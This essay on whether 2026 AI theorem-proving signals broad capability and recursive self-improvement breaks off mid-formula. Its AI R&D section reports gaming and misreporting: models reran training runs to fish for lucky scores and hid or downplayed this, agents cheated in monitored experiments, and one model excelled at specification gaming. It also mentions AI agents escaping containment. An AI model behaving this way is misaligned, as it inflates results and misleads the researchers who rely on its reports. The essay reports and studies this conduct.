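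Nearly all the tasks behind these doubling times involve software, machine learning or computer security. They have clear instructions, and a program can score the result. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons. Agents also do worse on messy tasks that resemble ordinary work. The horizons are therefore good evidence of progress beyond theorems, but only in other work that is easy to check.

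### The case for acceleration and the case for steady growth

Some of the evidence for acceleration appeared before the autumn's theorems. According to Todd, Claude Mythos Preview seemed to make about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. The November scores on Epoch AI's index then came out well above the trend line. METR (2026), which tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, called it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. A possible cause is AI itself, which METR estimated in November had roughly doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

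The theorems are also an argument that AI is improving faster. In January, solving a minor Erdős problem was news, and by November Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Epoch AI's index rose by less than 20 points in between. Anyone who thinks the improvement was steady has to assume that the gap in difficulty between an obscure problem and the most famous one in mathematics is much smaller for AI than for people. That is possible, because a problem's fame reflects how long people have failed to solve it.

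Faster improvement in AI doesn't explain the summer's proofs well. Todd suggested watching whether the next one or two major models would beat the trend on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5.5 Pro, in April, and Claude Fable 5, in June, scored only 1.6 and 0.5 points above the trend line that Epoch AI later fitted partly to their own scores. Over the next two months, while AI proved the cycle double cover conjecture and solved Astra's ten problems, no released model set a new record on the index. Astra was unreleased, so its August results may reflect progress that the index hadn't yet recorded. But a sudden rise in ability can't explain why Claude Fable 5, which was close to the trend, could solve five of the same ten problems.

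Todd also gives more ordinary explanations for a model that beats the trend. It may be a fluke, or its developer may be catching up with a rival or have used an unusually large amount of computing to train it. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier model, which suggests that it was much larger. Such a jump brings forward progress that would have come later, and a company can't keep making jumps of that size. Even the steady trend depends on rapid growth in the computing used to train leading models, which has increased fivefold a year since 2020.

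*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, said that this dependence would soon slow progress. Developers had been able to expand reinforcement learning very quickly because it used only a small share of their computing, and the essay predicted that the faster pace would end in 2026 or 2027, once that share was large. The November scores show no sign of a slowdown yet.

The evidence best fits one acceleration around 2024, followed by about two years of fast but roughly steady improvement. That steady improvement, together with bunched problems, far more attempts and lower costs, can explain most of the burst of theorems. The November scores are the best evidence for a second acceleration, but they come from two leading models, which are too few to establish a new trend.

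The next releases should help show whether AI is improving faster. If progress returns to the old trend line, the best score in July 2027 will be about 177. If it continues from 174 at 14 points a year, the best score will be about 183, which would suggest a one-time jump. A score near 192 would mean that the rate had doubled.

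## Whether skill at proofs carries over to other work

The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons consist mostly of mathematics and programming, so even a clear acceleration in them would not show whether progress is also accelerating in other kinds of work. Psychologists distinguish near from far transfer of learning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) illustrates near transfer with a driver who has only driven a Toyota Camry but can almost certainly drive a Honda Accord without lessons. Transfer is far if the new task has little in common with the old one. Applying skill at proofs to writing code would be fairly near transfer, while applying it to planning a wedding would be far transfer.

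### A warning sign named in advance

Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument about the Riemann hypothesis depends on when people named it as a warning sign. In the statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that people had named it more often than any other single challenge. After earlier results, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. That explanation doesn't work for a problem that people had singled out decades before any machine could attempt it.

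Naming a test in advance prevents people from choosing one to fit the result, but doesn't ensure that the test measures broad ability. In 1958 Simon and Newell named the world chess championship, and the program that eventually won could only play chess. People tend to choose these tests by asking what a person would need to pass them. Williams quotes Terence Tao, who said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. That is a good reason to expect a program that finds a proof to be inventive at mathematics, but a weak reason to expect it to be good at anything else.

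The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects more broadly to sceptics who deny that AI will do something, say afterwards that nobody ever denied it, and then name a new test. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and hacked websites, and when AI solved Millennium Prize problems. He thinks both have now happened.

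Some sceptical claims now look less plausible. In August, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), an essay on Schneier on Security, judged AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". OpenAI released its Navier-Stokes solution the next month. Anyone who expected AI to fail at such problems for lack of general ability should now be less confident of that view. But someone who always limited the claim to work that is hard to check, as Gary Marcus roughly does, hasn't changed the test.

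### Why mathematics may be a special case

Mathematics has proofs that are easy to check, exact statements, and a vast written record to train on. Few other kinds of work have all three. The astrophysicist Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, compares mathematics to chess. Both have formal rules, so he thinks machines that apply rules step by step were always going to do well at them. Other sciences depend on experiments, and nobody can derive mountains or societies from axioms.

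The comparison with chess makes proofs sound too easy, since EQP applied its rules perfectly and still couldn't prove most theorems. Frank's point about experiments is stronger. A model can design a drug trial, but it can't find out the result by thinking longer. This limits how fast AI could advance medicine, even if its medical reasoning were excellent.

AI models' skill hasn't always carried over even from one branch of mathematics to another. In an interview with Epoch AI, recorded before the surge of 2026, Daniel Litt said that models were better than he was at proving inequalities but not very good at algebraic geometry or number theory. He said they made a real attempt at questions in combinatorics, but in algebraic geometry they mostly looked for something similar in the literature and added one or two steps. Litt suspected that there was more training data on inequalities, and models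 can also explore them by writing code.

But this gap narrowed within months, since several of the autumn's most celebrated results were in number theory. Litt had also said that he saw nothing special about mathematics. He thought the main obstacle there, as in other work, was that models couldn't do anything that took a person six months. He expected models to produce good mathematical research at about the same time as they could complete software projects of that length.

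The order in which abilities arrived is another sign of unevenness. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, observes that AI reached superhuman research before broad real-world autonomy, although companies were training models for both. If both depended on one general ability, we would expect them to arrive closer together. A reader asked in reply what "broad real-world autonomy" meant and how research differed from it. The question is fair because the comparison depends on what counts as reaching each.

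### Training a model on mathematics alone

Researchers can test transfer directly by training a model only on mathematics and then giving it other tasks. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first tested over 20 downloadable reasoning models and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not improved on other tasks.

The team then trained two copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning, imitating solutions written by a larger model. The other learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for right answers. They scored similarly on the 2024 AIME, at 52.0% and 55.7%. On programming problems, the fine-tuned copy fell from 29.7% to 21.9%, while the reinforcement-learning copy rose to 40.6%. On a test of following instructions, the fine-tuned copy fell from 69.2%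 to 42.3%, while the reinforcement-learning copy stayed about level at 70.0%. Models with similar mathematics scores can therefore differ greatly on other work, depending on how they were trained.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the reinforcement learning on Qwen and Google's Gemma 3, using problems from the same collection. The table gives scores, in per cent, before and after training.

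| Test | Qwen (Huan and colleagues) | Qwen (Cheng and colleagues) | Gemma (Cheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
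| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

In both studies, practice at mathematics made Qwen better at programming and science. Gemma got slightly worse at science and planning, but it had also gained little at mathematics, so there was less to carry over. On a test of using software tools, however, Gemma's score rose from 43.3% to 52.6%, while Qwen's fell from 30.9% to 22.7%.

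Before any training on mathematics, the same Qwen model scored 10.7% on the planning test in one study and 54.3% in the other. The difference must come from how the two teams ran the test, perhaps from how they treated answers in an unexpected format. So most of the 55-point gain that Huan and colleagues measured was probably not a gain in planning.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the mixed results to a change in which strategies a model prefers. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training Qwen on mathematics, and sorted the answers by approach. The average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Training had made the model use some of its existing strategies more often and others less, which helps on new tasks that need the favoured strategies and hurts on tasks that need the neglected ones. About 13% of the answers after training used an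 approach missing from the 16 earlier answers to the same question, but a larger earlier sample might have contained it.

A smaller result from October 2026 also suggests that how a model practises matters. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, a model that learned to find and use material for itself while solving mathematics problems gained 1.7 points on a search test and 2.3 points on a test of learning from complex documents. Models that practised with fixed material scored below the baselines on both tests.

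These experiments used models with 4 billion to 14 billion parameters and relatively brief training, mostly on problems with short answers. The systems that proved theorems in 2026 had far more training, including on proofs, and their skill might carry over more to other work. Nobody outside the companies that built them can run the same experiments on them.

### Rising together without transfer

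Scores in two subjects can rise together even if practice in one does nothing for the other. If a school hires better teachers in every subject, marks will rise in both mathematics and history. AI companies similarly train one model on mathematics, code, medicine and much else, and they keep adding data and computing power for all of it. Someone who sees only the final scores could mistake the effect of this common cause for transfer between subjects.

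In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model on one subject at a time, with 5,000 problems per subject. The table shows how many percentage points the model gained in every subject.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
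| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The logic problems were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Practising them improved the model's mathematics almost as much as practising mathematics did. These problems are unlikely to have taught the model algebra. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had already learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and that almost any practice at solving problems could then draw this knowledge out. The model improved much less at logic and puzzles without direct practice, and they think these were rarer in the pretraining text.

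The gain on the science test may show little more than that the model learned to finish an answer properly. The test offers four options per question, so random guessing would score about 25%. The model scored about 10% before training on mathematics, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer, and only 19.6% afterwards.

If skill at proofs transfers, more practice at proofs should by itself make models better at diagnosis or law. If shared training methods explain the gains instead, success at theorems is a sign that the methods work, but progress in medicine still needs medical data and a way to score the answers. The slower progress on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks that developers hadn't focused on, fits shared training better. Rising scores in the many fields where companies do put in the effort can't settle the question, because both explanations predict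 them.

### Diagnosis and forecasting

Microsoft's diagnosis study, which *Science* published in October 2026, tested a system called MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with limited information and has to ask questions and order tests before it names a disease. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes how a single large language model plays five doctors:

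- one keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases
- one picks up to three tests per round that would help to tell them apart
- one looks for evidence against the favoured diagnosis
- one watches the cost and can veto expensive tests of little value
- one checks the reasoning for contradictions

In one case a patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own investigated nerve disease and never found the cause. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

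Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports these results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the journal | 83% | 36% (with reference materials) |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

Diagnosing these cases is very different from proving theorems, but the answers are still easy to check because each case has a known diagnosis. The physicians were generalists, who in practice could refer a patient with a puzzling illness to a specialist. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation didn't establish what would happen to patients, and that a hospital study is planned.

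A physician writing for Yesil Science's *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (2026) thinks that MAI-DxO's performance still comes mostly from its underlying models. MAI-DxO therefore relies on the same general kind of model as the theorem results, but probably not on the same models. The study also examined GPT-5 and o3, both from 2025, on their own. If MAI-DxO ran on a model of that generation, it was skilled at diagnosis before AI solved famous open problems, which fits shared training better than skill carrying over from proofs.

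Forecasting is further from mathematics in one respect, because nobody can check an answer until the outcome is known. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), Ben Wilson compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting site, using questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026 but had been 20 points in spring 2025. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines and had never been won by an AI.

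Checking forecasts is noisy as well as slow. Suppose each of a set of events has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% for each while another says 60%. Under a standard logarithmic score, the better forecaster's expected lead reaches twice its standard error only after about 350 independent questions. Lean can settle whether a proof is correct in one run. Improvement at forecasting is therefore better evidence than another theorem that a model's skill extends beyond proofs and code. Still, forecasts are eventually scored, and developers can train a model on past events it hasn't read about.

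The forecasting bots usually combine a general language model with software that searches for news and averages several forecasts, so their improvement is partly due to that software. They also didn't necessarily use the models that proved the theorems. Skill at proofs doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting, either. Mowshowitz reports that Claude, when asked how likely a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was within 40 days, said 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Claude's estimate was far off, but it is only one forecast.

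### What a count of proofs leaves out

On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. In a passage that Frank quotes, they called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

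Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, explains why a count of theorems is a poor measure. A computer could start from the axioms, apply the rules of logic, and produce endless correct theorems that nobody wanted. It could also solve open problems if it first conjectured every possible statement in alphabetical order. A theorem is valuable because it answers a question people care about or helps them understand something.

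AI has been much worse at finding such questions. Kevin Buzzard, quoted in Red Sky Alliance's *Solving an Old Math Problem*, called machines "abysmal" at it, saying their questions are boring, obviously true or obviously false. He pointed out that famous conjectures are named after the people who posed them, not those who settled them. After the ten results in August, Noam Brown of OpenAI also said that Astra wasn't building new branches of mathematics, according to The Algorithmic Bridge.

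Comparing a model's proofs with its questions in the same subject gives useful evidence about breadth. A model that can prove a research-level theorem in group theory clearly knows a lot of group theory, so ignorance can't explain why it asks dull questions about the subject. A more likely reason is that a program can check a proof but can't score how interesting a question is. We would expect this gap if ability depends heavily on what developers can reward.

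The line between solving a problem and building theory isn't sharp, though. Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof, which Mowshowitz quotes, describes the kind of connection Tao had expected. An older argument by Stepanov proves a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. It relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function is zero at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge steered the work towards imitating multiplicity with theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude then suggested chaining about √X of them together to study the primes up to X, which Alpöge thought would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Alpöge chose the direction, but Claude's suggestion was more than routine calculation.

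An AI proof may at first lack the human understanding that De Toffoli and Duede ask for, but people can sometimes supply it later. Less than two weeks after OpenAI released its partial Riemann result, experts had worked through the proof, and one called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

The weakness at posing questions may not be permanent either. Litt wrote in September that AI was arguably still worse than people at building theory, asking questions and explaining, but he advised mathematicians not to plan around this because models were improving too quickly. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, the mathematician Baker (2026) expects AI to be at least as creative as the most creative living mathematicians "pretty soon".

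For now, these other tasks limit how much research speeds up when proofs get faster. Suppose that finding and writing proofs takes a third of a mathematician's working time (an invented figure). If AI did that part instantly and everything else took as long as before, the mathematician would finish only 50% more projects. Litt made a similar point about searching the literature in his interview with Epoch AI. Models had become better at it than Google, but he doubted that this had made mathematicians more than "a percent or two" more productive, because searching was never their main constraint. The same arithmetic applies to AI research, where people also have to judge which ideas are worth testing.

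## What AI research needs beyond proofs, and how AI did when tested on it

Judging which ideas to test is only one part of AI research, and some other parts are much closer to mathematics. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI automates each one, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI needs little or no human help). Epoch AI made the list because forecasters tend to extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure. A shorter list is enough to compare AI research with proving theorems.

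| Part of the work | Example | Closest equivalent in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Why do models bluff? | Posing a conjecture |
| Devising a method | A new way to reward honest answers | Finding the idea for a proof |
| Writing code | Adding the reward to the training program | Writing the proof in Lean |
| Running experiments | Training models with and without the reward | None |
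| Interpreting results | Deciding whether a two-point gain is real | Checking a proof, without a reliable checker |
| Deciding what to scale | Choosing methods for the next large model | None |

Writing code is the part of AI research most like proving a theorem, because tests catch many mistakes quickly. Devising a method takes a similar kind of invention, but only experiments can show whether it works. The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

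### Noise, cost and scale

An experiment gives evidence for an idea but can't prove it, whereas Lean gives the same result every time it checks a proof. Suppose a new training method raises a model's score by 1 point on average, and chance differences between training runs have a standard deviation of 1 point (invented figures). If a researcher trains one model with the method and one without it, the model trained with it will score lower about 24% of the time. Reducing that to below 1% takes 11 runs of each kind.

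Runs also take time and computing power. OpenRSI, a research community that builds tests for AI research agents, lists a pretraining task that takes 18,432 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, or 18 hours on 1,024 of them. Twenty-two such runs would take over 400,000 chip hours.

Researchers therefore try most ideas on small models first, but a small-scale result may not hold at large scale. Suppose a trick lowers a small model's error rate from 20% to 19%, but each tenfold increase in computing cuts the error rate by only 10% with the trick, compared with 12% without it. With 1,000 times as much computing, the error rate is 13.9% with the trick and 13.6% without it, so the trick makes the larger model worse. Mathematicians run a similar risk when they trust a pattern from small cases, but they can remove it by proving that the pattern always holds.

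### AlphaEvolve

The strongest bridge so far from mathematical search to better AI is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov and colleagues describe how it improves programs:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the results.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs found so far and shows them to Gemini.
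3. Gemini proposes changes to the code.
4. The scoring program runs each new version.
5. Good versions join a database that keeps a variety of approaches, and the cycle repeats.

This resembles GPT-f's loop, with a score in place of a proof checker. A score can be more helpful than a valid-or-invalid result because the search can build on a version only slightly better than the last.

One of AlphaEvolve's results is a method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of single numbers. The school method needs 64, and Volker Strassen's method from 1969 needs 49. The saving compounds for larger matrices, which can be cut into blocks, and the blocks into smaller blocks. For two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, AlphaEvolve's method uses 1 − (48/49)⁶, or about 12%, fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

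The savings in Google's own training came from different work, in which AlphaEvolve searched for better ways to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces that suited Google's chips. Google DeepMind reported that the method it found made one important routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

Those two figures imply that the routine took up only about 5% of the training time, so even eliminating it would have saved no more than that. A 1% saving is worth a lot of money to Google, but halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of that size. Recursive self-improvement would also require Gemini to get better at finding such savings, and this one makes it cheaper to train without making it noticeably better at finding the next.

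### Why a faster algorithm may not speed up training

OpenAI's October 2026 method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^(9/4) steps instead of the school method's n³, but it may be no more useful for AI training than a 1% saving. These step counts leave out a constant factor. If the new method's constant were a million times the school method's (an invented figure), the new method would be faster only for matrices with more than 100 million rows. At two bytes per entry, one such matrix would fill 20 million gigabytes. The matrices in AI training usually have thousands or tens of thousands of rows.

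A proof that counts steps also leaves out the effects of hardware. AI chips can do a multiplication and an addition in one operation, so a method that replaces multiplications with extra additions may save no time. The chips often spend much of their time moving numbers to and from memory, and the cleverer methods tend to move more of them. Rounding errors can also build up faster. AlphaEvolve's work on the Gemini routine avoided these problems because it was scored by running time on real chips.

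Many of the famous results of 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis, don't supply an algorithm. If they have any value for AI research, it is more likely to come from the skill that produced them than from the theorems.

### Programs that rewrite AI programs

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much more direct link between theorem proving and self-improvement. His "Gödel machine" would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Huxiu's *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, calls this requirement nearly impossible to meet in real engineering. Better provers don't remove the main obstacle, which is that nobody can state precisely what "beneficial" means for a program that has to write good essays or run experiments.

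Current systems test whether a change helps instead of proving that it does. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents that modify their own code and selects among them by their scores on programming tests. Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model and measures the effect. The start-up Weco's AIDE² uses one agent to improve another. According to Huxiu, it took eight days to beat a version that human engineers had tuned for two years, though some of its speed-ups turned out to be false.

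People and AI also make quick progress together when a task has a clear numerical score. In METR's small pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and spent eight hours making a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight.

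### Inventing a training method

A harder test is whether AI can carry out a whole project, from having an idea to showing that it works. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) set this task for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. With 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, each model had to invent a post-training method (one used after pretraining) that beat a strong existing method. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method recently published by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper.

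On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. But it slowed training considerably, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for that. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Fable 5 and Sol both overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky one would make a useless method look good. The best of ten equally good runs will, on average, score about 1.5 standard deviations above the true mean. Their reasoning shows they knew the reruns would inflate the score, and Fable 5 called its own "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out. A person therefore had to check everything, which used up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

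Newer models had probably seen the published paper during training, but they still fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method without crediting it. Fable 5.1 started to do the same but gave up after several bad experiments. Even with the paper's full text, Fable 5 didn't match that result. A lack of ideas can't fully explain these shortfalls, because models that had the idea also struggled to make it work.

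*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities at frontier AI research, so its score may understate what the company's models can do internally. Results on one target method also don't establish how AI would do on others.

### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues removed the score altogether. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, an AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how a language model's personality traits are structured and how far researchers can control them. The other was how to build a detector for changes in the character of the data fed to a certain kind of model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own thinking and writing, and further credits for experiments. The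 researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who predicted beforehand how this would go, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

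The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable, and the authors recognised some of their own early ideas in them, but the agents' later judgement was poor. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other dropped six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly because of small tests on artificial data, and then concluded that no detector of the desired kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. General models had made much the same mistake on the USA Mathematical Olympiad in 2025.

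Neither agent used half of its $3,000. AI reviewers recommended rejection in each of fifteen rounds of the agents' self-review, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such reviewers could one day supply a reward for training. But they note that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have favoured their own approach to the question. Some of the project's leaders are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, as they acknowledge. However, they repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw most of the same failures, though this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days.

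### Ten problems with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) got much better results from the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. They asked it to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and leaking private information, in small open models. Public tests already existed for all ten.

Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature and the other agents' results, write up a method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip, and get a score back. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five tests. If a method closed 60% of the gap to a perfect score on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 40%, but the geometric mean would be 0. This kept agents from concentrating on the easiest test.

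The top-scoring method for each of the ten problems also worked on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still helped on models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven problems for which people had submitted ideas, the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best idea from a group of 28 experienced safety researchers.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people is uneven. The human researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' top method was selected from roughly 150. Even if all 150 had been equally good, the top score would have been about 2.6 standard deviations above average by luck. But luck can't explain the improvement on the unseen tests, so the methods do work.

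Some agents also cheated, which a monitor caught in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of those 39, the agent reran the same method hoping for a lucky score, as Sol and Fable 5 did.

Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to AI building its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before that model had received most of Anthropic's usual safety training. After 60 hours and about 50 attempts, the early version reached a safety score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This suggests that the approach also works on large models, at least for the ten behaviours the score covers.

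### Judging research proposals

The most direct test of research judgement is to ask a model which of two proposals is better. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers rate 135 proposals and built a test from 92 pairs in which one researcher strongly preferred one proposal over the other. Other researchers agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 matched it in 60% of pairs, and the other models did no better than chance. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5's result is only just distinguishable from guessing.

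GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored close to chance, even though both came out after Fable 5. Scores were low partly because models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions in the marking guide not to.

But the results may reflect the difficulty of judging research as much as AI's ability. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The 77% applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because the preference was clear. A reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Nobody carried out the research, so the test measures agreement with experts' tastes and can't show whether the experts preferred the better projects.

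An earlier test, *TastyBench*, used how quickly a paper gathers citations instead of opinions. Leading models were also bad at predicting this, though the test's makers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of a project's worth.

### Scores and cheap attempts

In these tests, AI did best where a program could score its attempts, as in mathematics. Epoch AI's task doesn't quite fit, because Sol and Fable 5 could also measure their progress and still achieved very little. Part of the difference is that Owen and Bye compared them with a finished method that its inventors had refined and published, whereas Chen and colleagues compared AI with ideas that nobody had been allowed to revise. The results might have looked more alike if both tests had compared AI with the same thing.

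The compute an attempt needs also affects how much research judgement matters. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. If an attempt takes half an hour, a poor first idea does little harm, because the agents soon see the score and can try something else. The roughly 150 attempts on one problem took about 75 chip hours of training in total, which is 0.4% of a single run of OpenRSI's pretraining task. A team with enough compute for only one run of that size has to choose well beforehand, so research judgement matters most in the largest experiments.

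In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) uses this kind of evidence to argue that recent progress comes largely from training on checkable answers. He accepts that the gains in code and mathematics are real, but he doesn't think they show that models are improving in the other ways self-improvement would require.

### Turning research into scored tasks

One could reply that AI companies don't have to wait for models to acquire good judgement, because they can turn more research into tasks with a score. Proofs in ordinary language seemed hard to score until DeepSeek trained a grader on experts' marks. OpenRSI is now converting real model-development projects into tests with fixed scoring programs. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* claims that much of AI research is essentially software engineering, and if that is right, much of the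 work already has a score or could easily be given one.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* gives an example from practice, reporting that Sol worked from a fairly vague prompt. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks, but that the 81-page document describing the model doesn't mention it.

I think this reply is right about a large part of the work, but cost limits how widely it applies. The common form of reinforcement learning that compares 16 attempts at a problem would need about 295,000 chip hours for one round on OpenRSI's pretraining task, or about $590,000 at an assumed $2 per chip hour. A round on a school contest problem costs almost nothing. Companies can run smaller experiments, but then they have to know which results will hold at large scale.

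Models can also cheat to raise a score, and this becomes a bigger problem as they get better at finding loopholes. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* tested three models on training a small image classifier as fast as possible. Claude Fable 5 was the best of the three both at the task and at exploiting its rules. Hidden tests help against such cheating, as they did for Chen and colleagues. They help less when research looks convincing but contains serious errors that neither people nor AI can spot, a failure that Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*.

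Someone also has to decide what to measure. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people chose the ten behaviours and the tests for them, and an agent can't work on a problem that nobody has yet thought to measure. How much this slows AI research depends on how much of the research consists of improving scores on existing measures. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is of this kind, and outsiders have little way to find out.

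## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could build an even better machine, and there would then "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote this passage in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and object to its certainty. Better AI may well help AI research, but self-improvement can still stall if part of the research stays slow or new ideas get harder to find.

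According to METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a July note by two of the paper's authors, some people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any feedback from AI to AI research, while others use it to mean progress that no longer needs people. The paper instead examines when acceleration becomes self-sustaining, so that AI progress keeps speeding up even if the numbers of researchers and chips stay the same. AI could be speeding up research today without meeting that condition.

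### The part that stays slow

Suppose AI does a share f of the research s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole then speeds up by a factor of

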